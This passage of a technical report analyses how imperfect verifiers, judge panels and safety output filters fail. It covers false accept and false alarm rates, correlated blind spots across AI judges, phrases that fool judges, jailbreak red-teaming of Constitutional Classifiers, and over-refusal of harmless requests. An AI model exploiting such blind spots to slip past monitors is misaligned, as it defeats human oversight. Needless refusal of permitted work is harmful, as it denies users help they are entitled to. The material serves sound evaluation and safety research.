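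The study collected 1,000 scored answers for each of a few questions. It estimated the ROC curve from these answers, predicted the accuracy of resampling and best-of-N, and compared the predictions with simulated runs. Even in one example where the relative error was noticeable, the predictions were within one percentage point. This is good evidence for the formulas but weaker evidence that a developer could forecast accuracy, because the curve and the simulated runs came from the same answers. Forecasting is especially difficult for large *N* because, with 1,000 answers, a threshold that passes 0.1% of the wrong ones depends on a single answer.

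On one GSM8K question, different verifiers gave almost the same best-of-N accuracy up to *N* = 3 and then diverged. Their ROC curves were all flat at the lenient end, where a verifier can reject some wrong answers while losing almost no correct ones. The curves differed at the strict end, which matters only with more samples. On the whole GSM8K test set, verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters also tied at low compute and diverged at higher compute. A developer who compared them using two or three samples per question would see no reason to use the larger one.

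On both full test sets, resampling beat best-of-N at low compute, but the advantage disappeared at higher compute. Dorner and colleagues capped resampling at 25 draws and counted a question as wrong if no answer passed. Resampling often stopped after a few draws even when it required the maximum score. The threshold can't be set any higher than that, so a developer who wants a stricter check needs a finer-grained score.

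### New questions and new generators

A score that selects answers better than language model judges on one benchmark can do worse than them on another. Iyengar tested the Weaver score, which combines many weak verifiers, on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. With 4 to 64 answers per question, the highest-scoring answer was right 86% to 93% of the time on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for selection by language model judges. On GPQA, the highest-scoring answer was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge call.

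The judges are a weak baseline on MATH-500. On average, the eight judges in the data accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. Acceptance therefore multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by 0.507/0.931, or about 0.54. If the model gets a problem wrong half the time, 35% of accepted answers would still be wrong. The Weaver score did better because the top of its ranking was more reliable than the average accepted answer. On GPQA, the top of the ranking contained too many wrong answers.

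Changing the generator also changes the error rates, as it did for unit tests. Iyengar used 19 reward models to score wrong answers from two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller model's with 16 of the 19 reward models. Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. With these thresholds, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often with only 9 of the 19, about as many as expected by chance.

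An example with normally distributed scores shows how this can happen. Suppose a reward model gives a small generator's wrong answers an average score of 0 and its correct ones an average of 2, both with standard deviation 1. A threshold of 0.72 passes 90% of the correct answers and 24% of the wrong ones. If more polished writing raises all of a larger generator's scores by 0.4, the same threshold passes 95% of its correct answers and 37% of its wrong ones. Raising the threshold by 0.4 restores the original rates. The reward model separates right from wrong answers as well as before, but the developer needs some correct answers from the new generator to find the new threshold.

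### Problems that the model usually fails

Recalibration can't help if the scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. Bae examined this in November 2026, using stored scores for answers from Llama-3.1-8B. On GPQA questions that the model solved less than 20% of the time, nine reward models had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.52, about as good as guessing. On hard MATH500 problems, a Qwen process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, had an AUROC of 0.76, and the next best model had 0.60.

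Bae then used some of these models as verifiers on problems that the generator solved less than 30% of the time. Bae set the thresholds to accept 1% or 5% of wrong answers, with a budget of two attempts per problem on average. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

| Benchmark and reward model | False accept rate *m* | Correct answers accepted | Problems solved | Problems ending in a wrong answer | Wrong share of accepted answers |
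|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Qwen | 1% | 15% | 3.5% | 1.5% | 30% |
| MATH500, Qwen | 5% | 54% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 36% |
| MATH500, InternLM2 | 1% | 2% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 81% |
| MATH500, InternLM2 | 5% | 7% | 2.1% | 8.2% | 80% |
| GPQA, ArmorRM | 1% | 3% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 76% |
| GPQA, ArmorRM | 5% | 5% | 1.0% | 7.8% | 89% |
| GPQA, Qwen | 1% | 2% | 0.3% | 2.1% | 88% |
| GPQA, Qwen | 5% | 3% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 91% |

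A perfect verifier would have solved 25.6% of the MATH500 problems and 23.3% of the GPQA questions with the same number of attempts.

On GPQA, at least three quarters of the accepted answers were wrong even at a false accept rate of 1%, because thresholds that strict also rejected nearly all the correct answers. The generator's answers to these questions were wrong 88% of the time, so at *m* = 5% the accepted answers were about as unreliable as unchecked ones.

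The generator is small, and the scores come from a 2025 data release, so newer reward models may do better on these questions. The test still shows that choosing a verifier by its average accuracy is risky, because easy problems can hide poor performance on the problems the generator usually fails, where a developer most needs verification.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

So far a bad output has meant a wrong final answer. An answer key is an excellent verifier by that standard, but it also accepts solutions that reach the right answer through invalid reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for such solutions by hand in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*. They call these solutions "false positives" and define the false positive rate as the share of right answers with flawed reasoning. This report calls that a remaining bad share,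 not *m*.

Some solutions skipped essential steps or misread a definition. One assumed three values of an unknown function without justification and still got the right answer. The gap between grading by key and grading by hand persisted as the number of samples, *N*, grew. Flawed solutions made up a larger share of right answers on harder benchmarks. Specialization seemed to matter more than size, since a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower rate of such solutions than a general model with 70 billion.

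Lucky answers inflate coverage most, because a single one is enough to count a problem as solved. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would find the right one 23% of the time in 256 tries and almost always in 10,000. Wang and colleagues found that the gap between best-of-N and coverage was smaller when people checked the reasoning. Part of the apparent loss in selection therefore comes from answers that a verifier should reject.

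Models differ greatly in how often they reach right answers through invalid proofs. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had people grade the reasoning behind right answers to competition problems. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar final-answer accuracy, but also requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

One response is to check the argument itself. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, tested a system that rewrites an answer as a chain of justified steps, has language models judge each step, and either certifies the answer or declines. On GPQA, the solver's first answer was right 56.3% of the time. The system certified 105 answers in 300 attempts, and 92 of them, or 87.6%, matched the key. If the certified answers were all first answers, this would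 mean *m* of about 10% and *a* of about 46%. (The solver could submit up to three answers, so these rates are approximate.)

An outside language model then read the 105 certified arguments without seeing the key. It accepted between 61% and 68% of them, depending on how Gupta and colleagues combined the audits. It rejected 25 arguments whose answers were right. No person checked these verdicts, and some rejections may be mistakes, partly because the auditors saw shortened versions of the arguments. Other auditors accepted about 90% of the same arguments but barely agreed on which to reject.

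Some certificates also depended on an added premise, such as a choice of units or a narrower reading of the question. Answers certified this way matched the answer key 78% of the time, compared with 96% for the rest. The two groups contain different questions, so the premises may not have caused the difference. But a system that can add premises could prove an easier claim than the one in the question.

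Many of the system's false alarms arose before a judge saw the answer. In a diagnostic run with a different configuration, 52 of 88 completed problems never reached a judge because the program couldn't turn the answer into valid steps. Voting with a similar number of generated tokens answered the same share of questions as the system and was right on 82.9% of those it answered. The sample was too small to show which method was better.

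### Step-level verifiers

A step-level verifier, also called a process verifier, can guide a solution as the model writes it by rejecting bad steps before the model builds on them. But each accepted step still has some chance of being wrong, so the risk of an error grows with the number of steps. If each accepted step has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, and later steps never repair a mistake, a 100-step solution is sound only 37% of the time.

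*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) shows that small errors in a verifier's estimates can build up. In its first example, a program writes a string of letters, choosing each from *a*, *b* and *c*, and a string is good if it contains no *c*. An ideal sampler would return every good string equally often. If the verifier overrates any partial string ending in *a* by, say, 10%, the program picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. For strings of 10 letters, this shifts about 6% of the probability from some good strings to others. The share rises to about 55% for 1,000 letters and 98% for 10,000.

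Every string in that example is still good, so the program loses only variety. Quality falls in the second example, where the program writes zeros and ones and the reward is the share of ones. The ideal sampler writes a one at 73% of positions. The verifier's estimates are always within a factor of two of the truth, but they are one step late and don't reflect the newest digit. They therefore can't influence the choice of that digit, so the program writes ones only half the time, as it would with no verifier.

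A verifier's estimate can show that a step was a mistake even after the generator has taken it. Rohatgi and colleagues' method, VGB, uses this information by either adding a step or erasing the last one at each point, with probabilities that depend on the generator and the verifier. If the verifier rates a partial solution too highly, VGB enters it too often, but the same error also makes VGB more likely to go back. If the score for finished solutions is accurate, the errors in the scores for partial solutions cancel, and a long enough run returns solutions in the right proportions.

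VGB outperformed simpler methods on several measures in tests that included generating balanced brackets and Python test cases. However, backtracking takes extra computation and doesn't correct the final score, so VGB can still return a flawed solution if the final verifier accepts it.

### Grading proofs in ordinary language

Many mathematical problems ask for a proof rather than a final answer, so the verifier has to judge the argument. For the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues recruited 13 judges with experience in olympiads or national olympiad selection to mark 5,062 model-written proofs as correct or incorrect. When two judges graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time. On a test set of 292 proofs, GPT-5 agreed with the human label 89.3% of the time.

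That is close to human performance, but it leaves *m* uncertain. About 64% of the test proofs were wrong. If all of GPT-5's disagreements were false accepts, *m* would be 17%. If half were, *m* would be about 8% and *a* about 15%. Even then, about 47% of accepted proofs would be wrong on a problem where a generator's proofs are right 10% of the time. Some of the disagreements must be human errors, though, since Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that each judge was wrong about 5% of the time.

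Only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem, and o3 produced all but five of those. Most models were also worse at judging their own proofs than other models' proofs.

Dekoninck and colleagues also had OpenAI's o4-mini choose among eight of its own proofs. Picking any proof it judged correct, or the one it gave the highest mark, raised accuracy from 26% to 36%. Comparing proofs in pairs, as in a tournament, raised it to 47%. The first two methods stopped improving after five proofs, while the tournaments continued to improve. This is likely because yes-or-no verdicts and marks from 0 to 7 leave many proofs tied at the top, and a direct comparison can separate them.

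Finer grading is harder. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted subtle errors in correct solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and asked 20 models to grade them from 0 to 7. Two experts agreed with each other at 0.76, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and large disagreements count more heavily. No model agreed with the experts that well. The set contains only 48 solutions to six problems, but the planted errors test whether a grader notices one broken step in an otherwise convincing proof, which ordinary samples may not test.

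*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes how a grader can miss a fatal gap in a proof. Its grader, built on o3, scored 10.8% of proofs more than one point too high and 12.2% more than one point too low. It sometimes treated a false central claim as a missing justification and gave partial credit to an invalid proof. It also accepted sophisticated arguments whose key conditions nobody had verified. These errors are dangerous for selection because searching over many proofs favors those that make a fatal gap look small.

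*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which reviews this work for economists, cites more extreme failures. In one benchmark, some language model judges gave near-perfect scores to false derivations. In another, researchers altered true theorems to make them false, and the best model still "proved" about 29% of them. *Theorist Toolbox* concludes that verification has to come from a source that the prover can't satisfy by agreement.

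### Machine-checked proofs

A proof assistant such as Lean is a source of that kind. Its proof checker, called the kernel, has an *m* close to zero.

If a model finds a correct proof once in 100 attempts, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one. A proof checker would accept only the correct proofs, but if a grader accepted every correct proof and 5% of wrong ones, only 17% of the proofs it accepted would be correct.

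Formal proofs, however, have been harder to write. In the 2025 comparison by Dekoninck and colleagues, the best formal model solved under 19% of PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, writing in ordinary language, solved almost 83% of the problems they evaluated. The formal figure was already out of date, since a private system called Seed-Prover had reached 50% by using more elaborate search.

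Bae's 2026 study tested repeated search with a checker by replaying stored attempts by Llama-3-8B, a small general-purpose model, at MiniF2F, a benchmark of mathematics problems stated in Lean. The model solved 40% of the problems with an average budget of 16 attempts per problem, and attempts at a problem stopped once a proof passed. Using a larger model's record to decide which problem to try next added about two percentage points.

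Proof checkers could also help researchers measure the other verifiers. Gupta and colleagues propose formalizing some of their problems in Lean and using the results to test the judges inside their system and the outside auditors. Someone would still have to compare each formal statement with the original problem.

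## Repeating and combining checks

Few tasks have a verifier as strict as a proof checker, but a developer with weaker checks can run several on each output or run one several times. Unlike sampling more outputs, running more checks on the same output can raise the maximum achievable accuracy. The size of the increase depends on the rule for combining the verdicts and on whether the checks make the same mistakes.

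### Three rules

Suppose three checks each have the error rates of the filter in the earlier example, *m* = 10% and *a* = 1%, and that their errors are independent. If we already know whether an output is good or bad, one check's verdict on it then doesn't help predict another's.

| Rule for accepting an output | False accept rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One check passes it | *m* = 10% | *a* = 1% |
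| All three pass it | *m*³ = 0.1% | 1 − (1 − *a*)³ = 3% |
| At least two pass it | 3*m*² − 2*m*³ = 2.8% | 3*a*² − 2*a*³ = 0.03% |
| Any one passes it | 1 − (1 − *m*)³ = 27% | *a*³ = 0.0001% |

If the checks' errors are independent, requiring an output to pass every check multiplies the false accept rates together and roughly adds up the false alarm rates. Accepting an output that passes any one check multiplies the false alarm rates and roughly adds up the false accept rates. A two-stage filter, in which a second classifier re-examines only what the first one flags, works this second way. A majority vote, again with independent errors, reduces any error rate that starts below 50% and increases any that starts above it.

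Under the first rule, the false alarm rate cannot exceed the sum of the separate rates, and it is lower if the checks reject the same good outputs. But the sum can be large. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that verify citations, describes language models that tended to flag an entry as soon as one database lookup found no match. With up to five lookups, they caught 97% to 99% of bad entries, compared with 82% for a conservative rule-based tool. But they also flagged 43% to 48% of valid entries, compared with 5% for the rule-based tool. A system that resamples outputs could make up for false alarms at that rate by drawing again, but it can't replace a wrongly flagged citation with another one.

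### Bad outputs that fool every check

The 0.1% in the table depends heavily on independence. Suppose that 2% of bad outputs fool all three checks, while each check still accepts 10% of bad outputs overall. Each one then accepts about 8.2% of the other bad outputs, and the share that gets past all three is

$$0.02+0.98\times 0.082^3\approx 2.05\%$$

This is about twenty times the figure for independent checks, and adding more checks with the same blind spot can't bring it below 2%. The extra checks are still worth having. For a model that is wrong 80% of the time, resampling with one check has an accuracy ceiling of 71%. Three checks with this blind spot raise the ceiling to 92%, and three independent checks would raise it to 99.6%.

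*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) applies the same formula to questions that every model in a group gets wrong, and proves that correlations between pairs don't determine how common such questions are. In the example, the correlation between any two checks' errors is only 0.18. With the same error rates and pairwise correlations, anywhere from zero to 2.7% of bad outputs could pass all three checks, so a developer has to count those outputs directly.

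Blind spots can also be partial. In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, Han (2026) gives each bad output its own probability of passing a check. The bad outputs that survive the first few checks are mostly those with high probabilities, so later checks catch a smaller share of those that reach them. In one of Han's examples, the first check passes 30% of bad outputs, the second passes 51% of those that remain, and the tenth passes 86%. If half of all outputs are bad initially, 1.8% of those that pass all ten checks are bad. The independence formula predicts 0.0006%, which is about 3,000 times too low.

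More checks can make the accepted outputs worse. In another of Han's examples, checks pass good outputs 67% of the time on average, but very few of them are almost certain to pass. Accuracy rises from 50% with no checks to 79% with five, then falls to 62% with twenty, when only about 1% of good outputs are still accepted. Han constructed these examples and had not yet measured a real verifier.

Han also shows how to make that measurement. Two verdicts on each of a set of known bad outputs are enough to estimate the correlation, provided the outputs are the generator's own mistakes. Estimating the ceiling takes many more verdicts per output. In Han's simulations, five were barely enough to distinguish a case where 10% of bad outputs always pass from one where that 10% pass 97% of the time. With unlimited checks, accuracy would stop at 91% in the first case and approach 100% in the second.

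### When a majority vote lowers the ceiling

Formulas that assume independent errors are least reliable when the checks are repeated runs of one model. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), for example, uses one model to check each chain of reasoning three times and gives error rates that shrink exponentially with the number of independent attempts.

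Iyengar analyzes repeated calls with a model like Han's, but for majority votes. Each candidate output has its own probability θ of acceptance in a single call. Given θ, the calls are independent, so a majority of *k* calls (with *k* odd) accepts the output with probability

$$B_k(\theta)=\sum_{j>k/2}\binom{k}{j}\theta^j(1-\theta)^{k-j}$$

Voting amplifies whatever most calls favor. Nine calls turn a 70% chance of acceptance into 90%, and a 30% chance into 10%. The average of *B*ₖ(θ) over bad outputs is the false accept rate with *k* calls, *m*ₖ. Its average over good outputs is the true accept rate, 1 − *a*ₖ. As with a single check, the ceiling falls when the ratio of these two rates, *m*ₖ/(1 − *a*ₖ), rises. So *k* calls give a lower ceiling than one call exactly when

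$$\frac{m_k}{m_1}>\frac{1-a_k}{1-a_1}$$

Voting lowers the ceiling if it multiplies false accepts by more than it multiplies true accepts. An increase in false accepts alone isn't enough. In an example from Iyengar, 60% of outputs are bad. Of these bad outputs, 60% have θ = 0.75 and the rest have θ = 0.05, so a single call accepts 47% of them and voting over a very large number of calls accepts 60%. If 90% of good outputs always pass and the others never do, voting doesn't change how many good outputs are accepted, and the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. But if every good output has θ = 0.6, voting raises their acceptance from 60% to nearly 100%, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%.

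### Eight judges on two benchmarks

Iyengar tested the condition on the stored verdicts of the eight language model judges described earlier, assigning each call to one of them at random.

| Effect of nine calls instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | 1.05 times as high | 0.75 times as high |
| Acceptance of correct answers | 1.03 times as high | 1.07 times as high |
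| Average ceiling | about 72% either way | from 57% to 64% |
| Questions answered correctly | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 points with 4 answers, +4.8 with 64 |

On MATH-500, voting increased false accepts by slightly more than true accepts and lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If the judges had erred independently at their average rate of 50.7%, six or more would have accepted only about 15% of them. But independence wouldn't have made the vote much better, because a majority of nine independent judges with that error rate would still accept about 52% of wrong answers. On GPQA, most judges rejected most wrong answers, so voting raised the ceiling on 86% of the questions.

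Iyengar's first forecast for GPQA predicted a gain of 10 points with 64 answers, about twice the real gain. The forecast used the judges' average error rates across all questions, but their acceptance rates for both right and wrong answers varied with question difficulty.

An extreme case shows how that can create an imaginary gain. Suppose the judges can't tell right answers from wrong ones but are more lenient on easy questions. On the easy half of the questions, the model is right 80% of the time and a judge accepts any answer with probability 70%. On the other half, the model is right 20% of the time and a judge accepts any answer with probability 30%. Most correct answers come from the easy half, so on average judges accept 62% of correct answers and 38% of wrong ones. A forecast from these pooled rates would predict that nine calls raise the ceiling by 9 points. The calls would actually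 add nothing, because on any given question the judges treat right and wrong answers alike. When Iyengar instead used each question's own acceptance rates from a pilot sample, the forecast gain was 4.6 points.

### How much language models' errors overlap

A panel of judges from different companies might seem close to independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families. In the main task, they had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the answer key. The average correlation φ between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

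$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

For nine judges this gives an effective number of 2.2, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better on every dataset. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and using one judge per model family lowered the effective number to 1.9. Some of the shared errors could come from ambiguous sentences, on which people also disagree. But the panel was also worth only two independent votes on RewardBench, where the judges choose the better of two answers and the right choice is fixed.

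*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which studied more than 350 models, also found that models tend to make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models from different companies. A judge that makes the same mistake as the generator will mark the wrong answer as correct. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

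More recent work suggests that the problem persists. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same provider. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) reports that judges from different vendors share errors when assessing AI agents' actions. It also describes an earlier test of a seven-layer defense against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), in which failures were positively correlated in every pair of layers that could be compared. Most of that correlation disappeared among attacks of similar difficulty, so the layers probably failed together mainly because some attacks were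 hard for all of them, and such attacks get through regardless of why the failures are correlated.

Chen measured a shared blind spot by counting the problems that 67 models all got wrong. There were 17 among 330 MATH-500 problems (5.2%), more than twice as many as the pairwise correlations predicted. Some of the 17 may have faulty answer keys. The models were also solving problems, not checking answers, but a model that can't solve a problem is probably more likely to accept a wrong answer to it.

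Some blind spots are crude. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy verifiers, reports that single symbols or stock opening phrases raised the average false accept rate to 81% for Llama-3-70B and 67% for Qwen2.5-72B, but only to 15% for GPT-4o. If a model learned such a trick in training, a panel of judges that all have the same blind spot would offer no protection.

### Checks that fail for different reasons

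Having a different model check the work can reduce the overlap. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. Verifiers from another family improved accuracy most, and verifiers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the generator's. Han cites a similar result for 14 open models, which missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when someone else presented them.

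This is compatible with Kohli's discouraging result. Replacing self-checking with a judge from a different model family removes a bias toward familiar reasoning, but judges from several families can still share the mistakes that most models make. Combining different models still has some benefit over sampling one model repeatedly. Chen compared three models of similar accuracy with three samples from the best single model, and the mixed group's vote was right 2.7 percentage points more often on average. Error correlations were 0.42 between the models and 0.80 between the samples.

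Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language model judges with specialized decision models and found that the two kinds still made correlated errors. Passing cases from one kind to the other brought only small gains.

Larger gains can come from giving the checks different evidence. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared two verifiers for choosing among up to 26 patches for each issue in SWE-bench Verified. One wrote and ran tests, while the other read the patch and the record of the agent's work without running anything. The share of issues solved leveled off at 42% to 43% with either verifier alone and reached 51% with both. A single attempt solved 34.4%, and a perfect choice among the 26 would have solved 64.4%.

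The two verifiers had different weaknesses. The tests often couldn't separate good patches from bad ones, because both kinds passed. The reading verifier separated them better, but the agent's explanations could sway it even when the patch was wrong. A persuasive explanation doesn't change a test result, and the reading verifier may notice a bug that no test exercises. However, both verifiers start from the same issue description. If it is ambiguous and both misinterpret it in the same way, a patch that solves the wrong problem can pass both.

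## Output filters against rare harmful responses

When a verifier wrongly rejects a correct program, the system usually just has to draw one more sample. A false alarm from a filter on a chat service affects the user more, because they get a refusal or an answer from a weaker model. Nearly all traffic is harmless and can therefore be flagged by mistake. At a false alarm rate of 1%, someone who sends 50 harmless requests a day would be wrongly flagged about every other day. At 0.1%, it would happen about once every three weeks.

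A company therefore tends to set its threshold by how many false alarms its users will tolerate, and that threshold determines how many harmful outputs get through. With the bell-curve score from the first section, where the two classes lie three standard deviations apart, a false-alarm rate of *a* = 1% means missing 25% of harmful outputs, and a rate of 0.1% means missing 54%. In a million outputs with 100 harmful ones, the lower rate wrongly flags about 9,000 fewer harmless outputs but lets through 29 more harmful ones.

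Landy's threshold rule can also be used in reverse, to work out how bad a miss must be, relative to a false alarm, for a given threshold to be the best choice. A threshold with a 1% false positive rate is best if a miss is about 840 times as bad as a false alarm, and one with a 0.1% rate is best if it is about 85 times as bad. A company that moves to 0.1% because customers complained has, perhaps without noticing, adopted the lower ratio, which is far too low for responses that help with a weapon. To meet the 0.1% limit without missing more than 25% of harmful responses, the company needs a score with a separation of about 3.8.

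### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detail about a filter of this kind. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to stop Anthropic's Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate training examples from it. One classifier reads the user's request, and another reads the response as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

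Their prototype faced about 183 active red-teamers, people whom Anthropic paid to break it, for more than 3,000 estimated hours. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets detailed answers to most forbidden questions in a field. None succeeded, but the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. In the bell-curve model, a score that may reject 44% of harmless outputs needs a separation of only 1.4 to catch 90% of harmful ones. If it may reject only 0.4% of harmless outputs, it needs a separation of about 4. The prototype's success is therefore weak evidence about any filter that a company could deploy.

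For the next version, Sharma and colleagues set the false alarm limits first. They tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreak attempts while the whole system stayed within three limits:

- on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, false alarms could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points over the unguarded model
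- on single-turn WildChat requests, the false alarm rate could be at most 5%
- on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, false alarms could rise by at most 5 points.

Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson criterion, which minimizes *m* while keeping *a* below a limit. A looser limit is reasonable for OR-Bench because its prompts are deliberately hard and such prompts are rare in real traffic.

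The resulting system blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts of types excluded from its training data, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 conversations, so with sampling error alone, the true increase could be anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points.

This version covered only chemical weapons. With the prototype's broader constitution, the improved method had a false alarm rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic. Covering more topics thus adds false alarms, since each topic has its own harmless lookalikes. An average over all traffic can also understate the false alarm rate on particular topics. Sharma and colleagues report a more noticeable increase in false alarms on chemistry questions. If chemistry made up 2% of traffic and all the extra refusals fell there,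 0.38% overall would mean refusing 19% of chemistry conversations.

### Cascades

Running a strong classifier on every response takes a lot of compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a cascade, in which a lightweight first classifier screens everything and a stronger one examines only what the first flags. The first classifier is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model as it writes. The model produces these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no compute. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a second language model reads the request and response together, and the system decides using a weighted average of the two scores.

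In a month-long shadow deployment, the classifiers ran on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without affecting users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of this traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%.

A cascade stops an output only if both stages flag it. Let *a*₁ and *m*₁ be the error rates of the first stage, and *a*₂ and *m*₂ those of the second stage on the outputs it receives. Then

$$a=a_1a_2,\qquad m=m_1+(1-m_1)\,m_2$$

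The stages' false alarm rates multiply, so the first stage can raise a hundred times more false alarms than users would accept. For example, a first stage that uses the bell-curve score with a separation of three would miss 61% of harmful outputs if it blocked outputs by itself with *a* = 0.05%. If it instead escalated outputs to the next stage, including 5.5% of harmless ones, it would miss 8%.

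The second stage can't recover that 8%, because those outputs never reach it. Even a perfect second classifier would leave *m* at 8%, and one that catches 90% of the harmful outputs it receives would leave it at 17%. A developer should therefore choose the first threshold based on how many harmful outputs it misses. Cunningham and colleagues did this in an earlier cascade, choosing a first threshold that flagged the vast majority of harmful examples from internal red-teaming.

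In that earlier cascade, the first stage was a language model that used about a third as much compute as the second, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second. The cascade therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. With a probe that uses almost no compute and 5.5% of traffic escalated, the fraction falls to about 0.055. This is about an eighth as much, which matches the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

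The probe also makes different mistakes from the language model classifiers. On jailbreak attempts, the classifiers' scores correlated more with each other than with the probe's. Averaging the probe's scores with one classifier's worked better than averaging two classifiers' scores, as the earlier results on correlated checks would suggest.

Checking a response while the model writes it adds a source of false alarms, because one flag stops the rest of the response. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a spurious flag, a 1,000-token response would have a 0.1% chance of being cut off, which is twice the refusal rate of the whole system. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's score over neighboring tokens, so that a single odd value doesn't trigger a flag.

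### What the refusal and red-team figures measure

A refusal rate includes correct refusals:

$$\text{refusal rate}=q(1-m)+(1-q)\,a$$

If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful and the filter catches 90% of those, a refusal rate of 0.05% implies a false alarm rate of about 0.041%, and 18% of refusals are correct. If 1 in 2,500 is harmful, the same refusal rate implies a false alarm rate of about 0.014%, and 72% of refusals are correct. So 0.05% is an upper limit on the share of traffic that the filter wrongly refuses, but we can't work out from it alone what share of refusals are correct.

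Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the earlier figure of 0.38%. This exaggerates the progress because the older figure is the share of conversations refused beyond the model's own refusals, while the newer one is a share of individual queries. When they compared four designs, the older one had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

| Design | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries |
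|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and response classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
| Cascade of two language models | 28 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 |

The final design's clearest gain is its lower cost. It refuses slightly more traffic than the two earlier designs, and the evidence that it is more robust is that red-teamers found only one vulnerability in 198,000 queries. At the oldest design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The rates are also hard to compare because the designs guarded different models and the red-teamers' questions and rewards changed between tests.

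The last column measures how much searching a successful attack takes, so it isn't a false accept rate either. It is the number of high-risk vulnerabilities divided by all the queries that red-teamers sent while searching for them. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions. The rate also depends on who is searching. Experts outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two language models, with substantial effort and automated tools.

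### Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with much broader filters. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, responds instead. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said the filters affected less than 5% of sessions on average and acknowledged that they would catch harmless requests.

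A share of sessions is hard to compare with a share of queries. If sessions averaged 20 requests, flags in 5% of sessions could mean that 0.25% of requests were flagged, if each affected session had one flag, or as many as 5%, if every request in those sessions was flagged. The average also didn't show how heavily the flags were concentrated in biology and chemistry. Anthropic had arranged for most requests in those fields to go to Opus, so the false alarm rate for a biology student was close to 100%.

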